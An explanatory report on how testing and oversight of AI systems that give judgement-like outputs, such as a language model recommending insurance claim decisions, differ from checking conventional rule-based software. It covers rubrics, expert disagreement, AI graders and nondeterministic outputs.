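# How oversight of AI systems with judgement-like outputs differs from oversight of conventional software

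## Rules, statistical models and generative systems

Overseeing a computer system means testing, monitoring and reviewing it, and assigning responsibility for it, to keep its behaviour acceptable. Engineers and regulators developed most of their oversight methods for conventional software, meaning programs that follow rules people wrote. Someone writes down what the program must do and later compares its behaviour with the document. If the document is precise enough to check an output against, it is called a specification.

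Since the early 2020s, organisations have also used generative systems, which are products built on a model that produces text, images, code or actions by sampling from probabilities learned from data. Examples include ChatGPT and Claude. Many of the requests people make are routine, but many others call for an assessment, such as whether a contract clause is risky or which of two job applicants looks stronger. Such an assessment is a judgement-like output. Like a person's opinion, it expresses a view based on weighing considerations, and competent people may disagree with it. Often no written rule settles whether it is right, which makes it hard to apply oversight methods that start from one.

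### How engineers check conventional software

The US Food and Drug Administration's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) is one of the fuller public accounts of the older practice. It is guidance for companies whose medical devices contain software or depend on it, and the agency still posts it, with a note pointing manufacturers to the quality regulation now in force. The guidance starts from requirements. It defines a requirement as anything that people need or expect from a system or its software, whether customers state it or merely imply it, so a requirement can be vague and unwritten. A specification is a document that states requirements, usually together with the means of checking that the product conforms to them.

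Verification is the check that the product of each stage of development meets the requirements specified for it. Validation is the check that the finished software serves its intended need. The FDA spreads this work over the whole life of a program, from planning and requirements through design, coding, testing and installation to maintenance and retirement. It also holds that a company cannot complete validation without an established requirements specification, which it says "provides a baseline for both validation and verification".

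Besides testing the software, teams have colleagues read new source code before it joins the product (code review), and someone with the authority to refuse a release must approve each one. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft framework for secure software development from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives typical examples of such practices, including documenting security requirements, verifying compliance at fixed checkpoints, and deciding in advance what to archive with every release, such as the code, third-party libraries and documentation. Teams handle non-security requirements in much the same way. When an output looks wrong, an engineer can find the rule and the line of code that implements it, and see which is at fault.

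### An insurer's claims desk

Suppose an insurer runs a desk for household claims. Version A of the desk is a rule engine, a program that applies written conditions to a structured record. It pays a claim if the policy was active on the day of the loss and the loss is under the policy's limit. Six cases test this rule fairly thoroughly: an active and a lapsed policy, each with a loss below, at and above the limit.

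Suppose a program approves claims under $5,000 and a customer claims exactly $5,000. The program refuses the claim, and verification finds no error because the code follows the rule. But the customer's contract covers claims "up to $5,000", so the rule is wrong, and validation should catch that. Whether a mistake is in the code or the rule, someone can identify it. Here, once an engineer changes "under" to "up to", the mistake is fixed for every customer.

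The insurer might add a statistical model that estimates how likely a claim is to be fraudulent. Nobody writes this model's rule. An analyst chooses the inputs (the size of the claim, the age of the policy, the number of earlier claims) and a fitting procedure finds the weights that best match past claims whose outcome the insurer knows. In logistic regression, a common and simple method, the estimated probability of fraud is

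p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

where the x's are the inputs, and the w's and b are the fitted numbers. A score of 0.07 is hard to call right or wrong about one claim, which is either fraudulent or honest. The analyst can, however, collect a thousand claims with scores near 0.07 and see whether about seventy of them turned out to be fraudulent. The check has moved from the single output to the batch, but it still ends in a comparison with fact, provided that somebody investigates the claims. And what the insurer does with the number, for instance sending everything above 0.3 to an investigator, is a written rule again.

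Version B of the desk is a language model. Its input is the claimant's letter, the policy wording and an instruction; its output is a recommendation to pay or refuse, with reasons. Such a model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From all the text so far it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

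T is the temperature, which the operator can often set. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end.

Suppose the text so far ends in "I recommend", and at a temperature of 1 the next word has a 0.6 probability of being "payment" and a 0.3 probability of being "refusal". The same letter will then lead to payment on most runs and to refusal on many others. Halving the temperature raises the odds of "payment" over "refusal" from two to one to four to one, and at a temperature close to zero the software almost always picks the likelier word. Each word it picks becomes part of the input for the words that follow, so a run that picked "refusal" will tend to continue with reasons for refusing. Many current models generate reasoning before they give a recommendation, so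 chance enters earlier and the recommendation depends on which reasoning was generated.

A claimant whose bicycle was stolen from a garden shed writes in her letter that she had "pulled the door to, as always". The policy covers theft only if the owner took reasonable care. Two experienced claims adjusters could disagree about whether she did, each with decent reasons. There is also no equivalent of the thousand scored claims, because only a ruling by a court or an ombudsman could later establish whether her care was reasonable.

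Only part of Version B is a model. In *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) divide products built on large language models (LLMs) into three layers. At the claims desk, the outer layer, which they call the system shell, would be the code that fetches the policy record and retries failed connections. The middle layer assembles the prompt, the text that goes into the model, and the core is the model itself. They argue that ordinary software tests work unchanged in the shell, need some reinterpretation in the middle layer, and are replaced by statistical evaluation in the core. They also warn that a fault in one layer can cause errors in another. If the shell swaps the day and the month in the date of loss, the model may well recommend, in fluent prose, refusing a valid claim, even though the fault is in the shell.

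### NIST's list of differences

The best-known official statement of how AI differs from ordinary software is an appendix to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. NIST is revising the framework, but version 1.0 remains the published text. Under Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, US federal agencies now use the term "super intelligence (SI)" instead of "AI". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the change does not alter the term's legal scope. This report uses "AI".

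The appendix lists fourteen items as "new or increased" compared with traditional software. NIST does not separate the new from the merely increased, although much of the argument about AI oversight depends on that distinction. The list covers AI in general, and only two items concern large pre-trained models, the kind behind Version B. Elsewhere in the appendix, NIST acknowledges that earlier frameworks could not handle the risks of generative AI.

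The first item on the list is missing ground truth, the established fact used to score an output. NIST warns that it "may either not exist or not be available", which are separate problems. Ground truth exists for the fraud model, but the insurer often lacks it because it investigates only some claims and records undetected fraud as honest claims. For the question of reasonable care, there may be no such fact to find. Software testers have long known a version of this difficulty as the test oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of determining whether an output is right. NIST adds in its chapter on measurement that a system meant to support or replace human decisions needs a human baseline for comparison, and that such baselines are hard to systematise because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. The insurer could compare Version B with its own adjusters and learn how often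 they agree, which is useful, but it would still not know which was wrong when they differed.

Several items concern drift and stale data. Drift is a change over time in inputs, context or model that makes earlier test results unreliable, and NIST expects it to require more frequent maintenance. The fraud model drifts when fraudsters change their habits. Version B's training text may be older than the insurer's current policy wording. These items apply to all machine learning and are not specific to systems with judgement-like outputs. Even Version A goes out of date when the insurer sells a new product, although an engineer knows which rule to edit. NIST's remarks on dependence on training data, and on changes during training that may fundamentally alter performance, also apply to machine learning in general.

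Opacity varies more between systems. NIST mentions systems with billions or even trillions of decision points and raises concerns about reproducibility. A logistic regression with ten weights is not opaque, because an analyst can work out a score by hand. Opacity is a larger problem for judgement-like outputs, and it is also harder to notice. Version B is opaque in NIST's sense, yet it gives reasons in plain English that a reader could easily mistake for an account of how the system produced its output.

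Systems can also fail in ways that nobody foresaw. NIST notes that it is difficult to predict how the emergent properties of large pre-trained models (roughly, abilities that appear with scale and that nobody programmed in) will fail, and that side effects cannot be detected "beyond statistical measures". Version A fails where its rule is wrong, and in the same way each time. Version B might treat a badly spelled letter less generously than a polished one with the same facts. Nobody would have written such a rule, so no code review would find it. The insurer would have to suspect the unequal treatment first, and then compare many pairs of letters.

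The last group concerns the immaturity of testing. NIST describes software testing standards for AI as underdeveloped, and says that developers cannot document AI-based practices to the standard expected of traditional engineering, except in the simplest cases. It also lists the difficulty of "determining what to test". Deciding this is moderately hard for the fraud model, whose inputs are a short list of numbers. It is harder for Version B, because the input can be any letter and the output any text. This difficulty and missing ground truth are the items on the list that matter most for judgement-like outputs, because a tester of Version B can be unsure both which letters to try and what a good answer to them would be.

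The last items on the list are privacy and computing costs, which matter less here. NIST does not consistently treat them as specific to AI. *Framing Risk* (2023), the web edition of an earlier chapter of the same NIST framework, counts privacy concerns and the energy demands of heavy computing among the risks that AI shares with other software.

### Is the contrast overdrawn?

While NIST was still working on the framework, Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, asked whether AI poses fundamentally different risks from the digital systems already running in places such as power plants. An experienced software engineer might well answer no. Large conventional systems can be nondeterministic, giving different outputs for the same input on different runs, for example when two processes compete for the same record. Many have outdated or unfinished specifications, and after twenty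 years of patches, there may be nobody left who understands the whole system. A generative system, meanwhile, behaves much more repeatably than its reputation suggests when its model version and settings are fixed.

The FDA's own figures lend this some support. The agency analysed 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. Of those, 192 (79 per cent) came from defects that manufacturers introduced when they changed the software after its first release. Written rules did not keep these programs under control once people began to edit them. The evidence is limited because the requirement to validate software took effect only in June 1997, so the figures do not necessarily describe software that had passed the full procedure. Still, the FDA presents its principles as applicable to any software. It also found it necessary to include a section headed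 "Software is Different from Hardware", much as NIST now argues that AI differs from conventional software.

Ma and colleagues also concede that conventional software is sometimes nondeterministic, but they reply that engineers can usually control or analyse the cause, whereas in a language model the variation is part of how it generates text. That is a fair answer about randomness, but it does not address the rest of the objection, because "unpredictable AI" tends to conflate three properties: randomness, the absence of a specification, and resemblance to human judgement. A few systems that the insurer might own show that these properties can occur separately.

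| System | Random? | Does a written rule settle what is right? | Resembles human judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, the rule engine | No | Yes | No |
| A program that picks one claim in fifty for audit by lottery | Yes | Yes, it fixes the odds | No |
| The fraud score | No | No, only later facts can | Hardly |
| A rule engine that fills in refusal letters, with reasons, from templates | No | Yes | Yes |
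| A language model that copies the policy number from a letter into a form | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Version B on reasonable care, with ordinary sampling | Yes | No | Yes |
| Version B on reasonable care, with the temperature near zero | Hardly | No | Yes |

Randomness mostly affects how much testing is needed. If outputs vary, one run per letter is too few, and the insurer has to estimate how often something goes wrong. Fixing the settings removes much of the variation and makes faults easier to reproduce, but it doesn't show whether a decision is fair. If Version B refuses the bicycle claim in all of a hundred runs, the insurer has learned only that the refusal is stable. Fixed settings also don't make the system consistent across different letters. Claimants word their letters differently, and Ma and colleagues point out that small changes to a prompt can noticeably change the output.

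Output that resembles human judgement affects how people read it. The template letters in the table come from a program as rigid as Version A, yet a claimant who receives one may think that somebody weighed her case. NIST observes that people often perceive AI systems as more objective than humans, whether or not that is correct. People can therefore trust a well-written recommendation without any test to justify that trust, even if every word of it followed from a written rule.

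The absence of a specification is the most promising candidate for a difference in kind, because conventional verification cannot start without a written rule. But insurers supervised human adjusters long before they had computers, also without a complete specification for reasonable care. They sampled the adjusters' files, capped the sums they could approve alone and heard complaints. Having to supervise software in this way is new. The insurer can also write more rules. It could decide that a shed counts as secure only if the owner locked it, and Version A could then handle the bicycle claim with a box to tick. That rule would be harsh on a customer whose lock broke that morning. Some insurers will accept such results more often than others, so the share of claims that no rule settles will vary between insurers, and somebody still has to say what a correct recommendation would be for those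 claims.

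## Deciding what counts as a correct output

A tester who has run a program still needs a way to tell whether the result is right. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that should recognise leap years. Given 1900, it returns "false". To judge that correct, the tester has to know that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, a rule she can look up. The test oracle problem is that for most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand is slow and expensive.

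Testers can usually decide the correct output in advance for Version A of the claims desk, the rule engine. If the policy is active and the loss is well under the limit, the tester writes down "pay" before running the program, and any other output means something needs fixing. For the stolen bicycle, three adjusters might write down "pay", "refuse" and "ask about the lock first". Even if all three agreed on "pay", Version B could word an acceptable recommendation in thousands of ways. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call correctness in such systems "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same request can have many acceptable responses, and what is acceptable may depend on who is asking.

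A stored answer can also be too lenient. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for tax work, includes a task in which a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which she would need to know if the sale was delayed. A test with "either date" as its expected output would have passed this reply.

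### How much experts disagree

The usual fallback is to ask an experienced person. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to measure how consistent such people are, called a noise audit, in which several professionals assess the same cases independently and the auditors look at the spread of their answers. The researchers ran audits at two financial services organisations, with about 70 professionals at one and 50 at the other. Managers wrote realistic case files, and each professional spent about half a day putting a dollar value on two to four cases. Everyone did this on the same day so that news of the exercise could not spread, and nobody told them that the study was about reliability.

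For each pair of employees, the auditors calculated a noise index by dividing the difference between the two valuations by their average. Valuations of $600 and $1,000, for example, differ by $400 and average $800, so the index is 50 per cent. Executives had expected an index of 5 to 10 per cent, but it averaged 48 per cent at the first organisation and 60 per cent at the second. People with five or more years in the job did about as badly (46 and 62 per cent).

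An audit at an insurance company is a closer match to the claims-desk example. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports the figures from Kahneman's later book with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The median difference was 55 per cent between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43 per cent between claims adjusters valuing the same claim. Kahneman describes the insurance calculation in much the same way as the earlier one, in remarks included in *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (Conversable Economist, 2019). On that reading, the difference is a percentage of the pair's average, so a typical pair of adjusters whose figures average $1,000 might propose $785 and $1,215.

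An auditor can see that something is wrong here without knowing the right payout. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to looking at bullet holes after someone has erased the target. If the holes are far apart, the shots cannot all have been close to the bull's-eye. But not all variation is a fault. Sibony stresses in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that noise means *unwanted* variability, so somebody has to decide how much variation to accept. An insurer may accept that two adjusters disagree about the bicycle, but still not want the claimant's payment to depend on which of them handles her claim.

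Replacing fifty adjusters with one model would remove the differences between adjusters, but results would still vary between runs. Strict and lenient adjusters could also no longer offset each other. If Version B is too strict about sheds, that error will affect every claim for a bicycle kept in one.

### Agreement beyond chance

For decisions with two outcomes, such as accept or refuse, the simplest measure is the share of cases on which two people agree. It flatters them, because they would agree on some cases even if they decided at random. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

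κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the agreement the tester observes and pₑ is the agreement she would expect by chance, given how often each person accepts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two claims officers decide the same 100 claims. Each accepts 70, and they agree on 80:

| | Second officer accepts | Second officer refuses |
|---|---|---|
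| First officer accepts | 60 | 10 |
| First officer refuses | 10 | 20 |

Two officers assess the same 100 claims, each accepts 70, and they agree on 80. By chance, they would both accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the claims and both refuse 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they would agree on 0.58. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. This puts the officers about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Even with 80 per cent agreement, the second officer would have paid 10 of the 30 claimants the first turned down.

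The same 80 per cent agreement can mean much less. If each officer accepts 90 of the 100 claims and they still agree on 80, they have not agreed on any refusals. Chance agreement is then 0.82, so kappa is slightly negative.

"Matches the expert" is therefore an incomplete standard. A system that copied the first officer perfectly would agree with the second on only 80 claims, so a tester has to say which expert she means and compare the system's agreement with the agreement between experts. Even this comparison can mislead. Suppose Version B accepts 50 of the claims that the first officer accepted and none that he refused. It agrees with him on 80 claims, as the second officer does, but because chance agreement is now only 0.50, its kappa is 0.60. By this measure the system matches him better than the second officer does, yet it accepts 20 fewer claims, because its disagreements with him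 all went against the claimant, while the second officer's went both ways.

The expert may also perform worse than the model. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave 12 licensed junior accountants simplified, well-defined tasks. Their accuracy ranged from 0 to about 90 per cent and averaged about 37 per cent, whereas Claude Opus 5 scored 100 per cent on all 20 of its attempts at four of the tasks. The accountants' errors were visible because the tasks had right answers, but an adjuster's mistake in judging reasonable care would not be.

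### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the single expected answer with a list of criteria, usually written by experts. The insurer might replace the stored answer "pay" with requirements that a recommendation cite the care clause, include a question about the lock if the letter doesn't mention one, and state no facts that aren't in the file. A rubric for the condo question could have included the August 2027 deadline.

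The best-known large example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It covers 5,000 health conversations and, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), scores the replies against 48,562 physician-written criteria, some of which add points while others deduct them. OpenAI also had physicians judge whether replies met particular criteria, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed these 60,896 judgements. Even with written criteria, the physicians, usually two per case, disagreed about whether a reply met the criterion in 22.5 per cent of cases.

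Most of the variation in the physicians' verdicts, 81.8 per cent, was specific to the particular case. The criterion they were applying accounted for 15.8 per cent, and consistent differences in leniency between physicians for only 2.4 per cent. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement but explained only about 3 per cent of the variation. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. For the insurer, this suggests that finding out about the lock may do more for agreement than revising the definition of care again.

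Physicians also agree more about some models' answers than about others'. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, two groups of physicians each made 82,500 decisions on the same answers from 11 models. The groups diverged badly on 5 to 7 per cent of cases for the three models with the best agreement, but on over 28 per cent for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Expert agreement measured on one model may therefore not carry over to its replacement.

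The design of an automated evaluation still makes a large difference. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared two ways of evaluating personal health assistants, one built on its own structured rubrics and the other on a set of principles already used in industry. Agreement with six experts, measured by kappa, was 0.787 for the rubrics and 0.431 for the principles. Rubrics show a developer what to fix and are good at catching omissions, but only those their writers anticipated. A reply can also earn most of the points and still reach a foolish conclusion.

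### Blind comparison

Saying which of two answers is better is often easier than grading either alone, and Sibony argues in McKinsey Quarterly that relative judgements tend to be less noisy than absolute ones. At OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used this method in *GDPval* to test models on professional work. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each with a human-made product such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the human's work and the models' without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

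The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6 per cent of comparisons with the human expert. To measure how well the graders agreed, Patwardhan and colleagues scored a preference for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human as 0, and took one minus the difference between two graders' scores. Agreement averaged 70.8 per cent. Two graders tossing coins, with no ties, would average 50 per cent, so experienced people still disagreed a lot when comparing outputs blind.

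The blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name. Comparison can capture qualities that nobody listed, but it mixes them together. Claude did particularly well on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. An insurer that only counted wins could therefore choose a letter for its appearance. The insurer also would not learn whether the winning letter was good enough to send, since a letter can win even when both are bad.

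### Checks that need no right answer

Some tests don't require deciding who is right. A metamorphic test changes the input in a way that has a known consequence for the output, then compares the two results. If the tester changes only the claimant's name, the recommendation should stay the same, whether or not the claim deserves payment. She has to change the name in both the letter and the policy record, or the mismatch will justify a more cautious output from Version B. Because outputs vary from run to run, she also has to compare refusal rates over many runs.

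Other changes should push the output in a particular direction. Raising the loss above the policy limit must not increase the payment, and adding that the claimant had left the shed open all week should not make the recommendation more generous. Ma and colleagues propose giving a code-writing model 100 differently worded descriptions of the same function and expecting working code from at least 95 of them. These tests can reveal unequal treatment, such as of badly spelled letters, but they cannot catch an error that affects both of the inputs being compared in the same way. For example, if Version B wrongly refuses every shed claim, it will still pass the name test.

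Choosing the relation can also take judgement. Changing a name should not affect the output, but changing an address might if the policy sets different conditions for different areas.

Hard constraints are simpler, and ordinary code can check them. The payment must not exceed the limit, the clause the letter cites must exist, and the date of loss must match the record. These checks have a clear right answer and can be run on every output, but a recommendation can pass all of them and still misjudge how careful the claimant was. Some test designers therefore combine methods. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of health care tests, includes tasks that a system passes only if it satisfies both the coded checks and a rubric.

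Ma and colleagues list one more automatic method, measuring how close an output is in meaning to a reference answer. They note that the hard part is setting the threshold. A claims desk has particular reason to set it carefully, because "we will pay" and "we will not pay" differ by one word.

### AI graders

Expert time is expensive, so developers often have a second model apply the rubric or make the comparison. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1, and OpenAI compared its verdicts with the physicians' using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising criteria that a reply meets and criteria that it fails. Physicians marked 77 per cent of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would usually be right, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician's agreement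 with colleagues in five of HealthBench's seven themes, and never ranked in the bottom third of physicians.

Newer graders do at least as well by this standard. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, a model whose weights anyone can download, on OpenAI's physician judgements. The model scored 0.698 and the physicians scored 0.672 on the same calculation, so the model was slightly better than a physician at predicting what another physician would say about a criterion.

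The new grader's scores are still not interchangeable with another grader's. *MeditronFO* also compared the new grader's scores for one model with those OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1. The new grader's scores were 6.4 points lower on the part of HealthBench that uses criteria several physicians had endorsed, but higher on the full test, so no single correction could reconcile the two graders. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites a larger effect from another health benchmark, where replacing the grader moved the pass rates of three out of four models by 9 to 22 percentage points. Human graders also differ. In one evaluation programme, two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. An insurer that changes its grader between two versions of the desk may mistake a difference in the graders' severity for a change in the desk's quality.

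Response length is also known to influence automatic grading. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 successor to HealthBench, contains 525 cases from clinicians' work and adjusts its scores for length. OpenAI used it to compare GPT-5.4 with physicians who had unlimited time and web access, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the model scored higher. When a model outscores physicians, the reliability of the scoring starts to matter more than the comparison with an average doctor.

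Automatic graders may also favour output that resembles their own. The automatic grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 65.7 per cent of the time, about five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for work by capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. Human graders also agreed less when a model's work was close to the expert's, which explains part of the drop. OpenAI also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, some because the grader had no internet access and others because it could run only Python.

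Using several graders can show whether a result depends on one of them. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) had three models from different companies judge GDPval work, and pairs of models gave exactly the same verdict 72 to 77 per cent of the time. However, agreement between models is only weak evidence that they are right, because they may make the same mistakes.

A more direct test is to plant errors. The insurer can take recommendations that its adjusters consider sound, change a policy limit or remove a decisive fact, and count how often the grader detects the error. Mughal and Bilal found that developers of automated oracles seldom do this. Of the 83 studies they reviewed, 13 used planted faults to assess the oracle, while 52 compared it with an existing oracle.

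### Where a verdict gets its authority

The same grader can be trustworthy in one use and nearly worthless in another. Mughal and Bilal explain why by distinguishing how an oracle reaches a verdict from what one would cite to defend it. "A language model judged it" describes only how the verdict was reached. The defence might rest on a written specification, the program's present behaviour, an earlier version, an independent program that does the same job, or criteria a person supplied. It might also rest only on what the model learned in training, which leaves nothing anyone can inspect.

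Suppose Version B refuses the bicycle claim and an AI grader approves the refusal. If the grader was told only to decide whether the recommendation was correct, the insurer has one model's judgement of another's. If the grader worked from the policy wording and the insurer's written guidance on outbuildings, the claimant's lawyer can read the same documents and dispute how the grader applied them. If the grader checked only that the new version agreed with last year's decisions, its approval is only as reliable as those decisions.

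In Mughal and Bilal's sample, the most common source of authority was a written description of the intended behaviour, used in 35 studies. But 42 studies reached verdicts without a specification, and 17 relied mainly on the model's own knowledge. These studies used language models to test software, mostly ordinary programs, and the review excluded tests *of* language models. Its counts are therefore weak evidence of how companies evaluate systems like Version B, though the distinction applies well to them. The claim that the source limits how far to trust a verdict rests on conceptual argument rather than measured error rates, and Mughal and Bilal accept that a bad specification can be worse than a good reference program.

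They treat a rubric as a specification if it is a lasting document that others can inspect, and as a personal criterion if somebody wrote it for a single run. So an insurer that approves its rubric and keeps it on file has partly closed the gap between Version B and Version A. How much of the gap it closes depends on how precise the criteria are. An output can be checked against "Asks about the lock if the letter does not mention one", but "Correctly assesses whether the claimant took reasonable care" only moves the original disagreement into the rubric.

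### Is the rubric a policy decision?

One argument is that no fact determines which recommendation is best, so whoever writes the rubric is choosing between values. On this view, that choice is a policy decision, and an organisation should not leave it to whichever engineer or supplier happens to assemble the test. A named person should approve the criteria, be able to change them, and be accountable for the results.

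A small example supports the first step. Suppose the insurer's rubric awards 3 points for applying the care clause, 5 for asking about the lock and 4 for reaching a decision the same day. A recommendation to pay at once under the clause earns 7 points, and a recommendation to ask about the lock before applying the clause earns 8. If somebody lowers the value of the question from 5 points to 3, paying at once scores higher, by 7 points to 6. The facts about the shed are the same, but the insurer now prefers speed to thoroughness, and developers who tune Version B to the rubric will build that preference into it.

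Real benchmarks involve choices of this kind. In two of the medical tests that *EvidenceAgentBench* describes, penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the difference between the leading models, so without those penalties the models' scores would have been much closer. Designers also choose which tasks to include. GDPval draws on the sectors that contribute most to US output. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject that approach and base a rival benchmark on fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, which leaves out insurance. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify HealthBench's shared criteria, and by majority vote about 70 per cent were normative rather than factual or procedural. That figure is uncertain, since the models' own estimates ranged from 71 to 91 per cent and they agreed with a kappa of only about 0.43.

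The argument is weaker where a criterion has a factual answer. Someone with the relevant knowledge should decide whether a reply gives the right dose or policy limit, and an executive's signature adds nothing. The owner's freedom to set criteria is also limited. An insurer cannot define "reasonable care" to suit its budget, because the phrase is in a contract and a court may read it differently. Owning the rubric would not settle the hard cases either. In HealthBench, the choice of criterion explained only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so most of the judgement remains with whoever applies the criteria.

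Conventional software also contains policy decisions that need an owner, such as the insurer's choice of "under $5,000" over "up to $5,000". Organisations already expect somebody to approve such rules, which is a good reason to expect the same for rubrics. The practical difference is that a manager can read the rule in Version A and see whom it excludes, while in a rubric the same decision is spread over the wording, the points, the pass mark and the model that does the grading. Since changing the grader alone can move pass rates by 9 to 22 points, an owner who approves only the rubric's text does not control the standard.

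## Testing when the same input can give different outputs

Once the insurer has decided what a good recommendation is, it still has to find out how often Version B produces one. An engineer can check Version A, the rule engine, with a unit test, which is a few lines of code that run one function on a fixed input and compare the result with the expected one. If the function pays a claim of exactly $5,000 today, it will keep paying that claim until somebody changes the code or the settings, so one run is enough to test that input on that version.

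One run of Version B on the bicycle letter is a single sample from a distribution of possible outputs. If the system handles this letter badly in one run out of ten, a single test will pass nine times out of ten, and the insurer would need 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. Programmers call a milder form of this problem a flaky test, which passes on one run and fails on another although nobody has changed the code. Huo and colleagues describe the same behaviour in tests of AI agents, and add that a developer who sees a failure may be unable to tell whether it comes from a real defect or from chance.

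What the insurer can measure is a failure rate, the share of outputs, over a stated kind of input, that break a stated standard.

### Why outputs vary even at temperature zero

Most of the variation comes from the random draw of each token. A generator produces the random numbers from a starting value, the seed, and fixing the seed makes it repeat the same numbers. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so there is no draw. The same letter should then produce the same text every time, but in practice it often does not.

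The first part of the explanation is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. In a common number format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and to 0.6 if it adds the last two first. A model computes each token's score from a vast number of such sums. A difference in the last digit doesn't matter when one token is well ahead, but it can swap the top two when their scores are nearly equal, and the rest of the output then continues from a different token.

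The second part is that servers process requests from many customers together in a batch to save time, and the underlying software orders its additions differently for batches of different sizes. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this as the main cause in September 2025. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025) quotes the lab as saying that a typical pass through a language model contains no step where that would matter, and that outputs vary because the server's load varies. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but customers don't choose which batch their requests join. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this, so the insurer's answer about a garden shed could depend on how many other people were using the same server.

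The lab ran a prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs, according to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte. After it rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 outputs were identical. Many of the 80 outputs may have differed only in phrasing, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier studies in which accuracy on the same set of tests shifted by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. The probabilities behind each token also shift, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that this may affect performance at higher temperatures, where random sampling would make the effect hard to notice.

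Making a model's output repeatable slows it down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for its version of the fix, against 61.5 per cent for the lab's original. An insurer that runs its own model might accept the slowdown in a test environment, where being able to reproduce a failure is worth the wait. An insurer that rents a model depends on what the provider offers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) reports that people still rely on temperature zero for repeatable results, both in regression suites and in AI graders. If the grader's output varies too, the same recommendation can pass on one run and fail on another.

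### How much a score proves

Suppose the insurer draws 500 past claims at random, runs Version B once on each, and finds that 460 recommendations meet its standard. The estimated success rate is 92 per cent. Its standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true rate, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500) ≈ 0.012

The usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 2.4 percentage points, so the true rate plausibly lies between 89.6 and 94.4 per cent. Halving the margin requires four times as many claims.

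A new version then gets 470 right. If the two versions were tested on separate samples of 500, this two-point gain could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error for the difference is about 3.2 points. But if both versions faced the same 500 claims, the insurer can look at the claims on which they disagreed. Perhaps the new version corrected 12 old errors and introduced 2. A fair coin would split 14 tosses at least that unevenly about once in 77 tries, so the improvement is probably real. If the new version corrected 30 errors and introduced 20, the gain would still be 10 claims, but a coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

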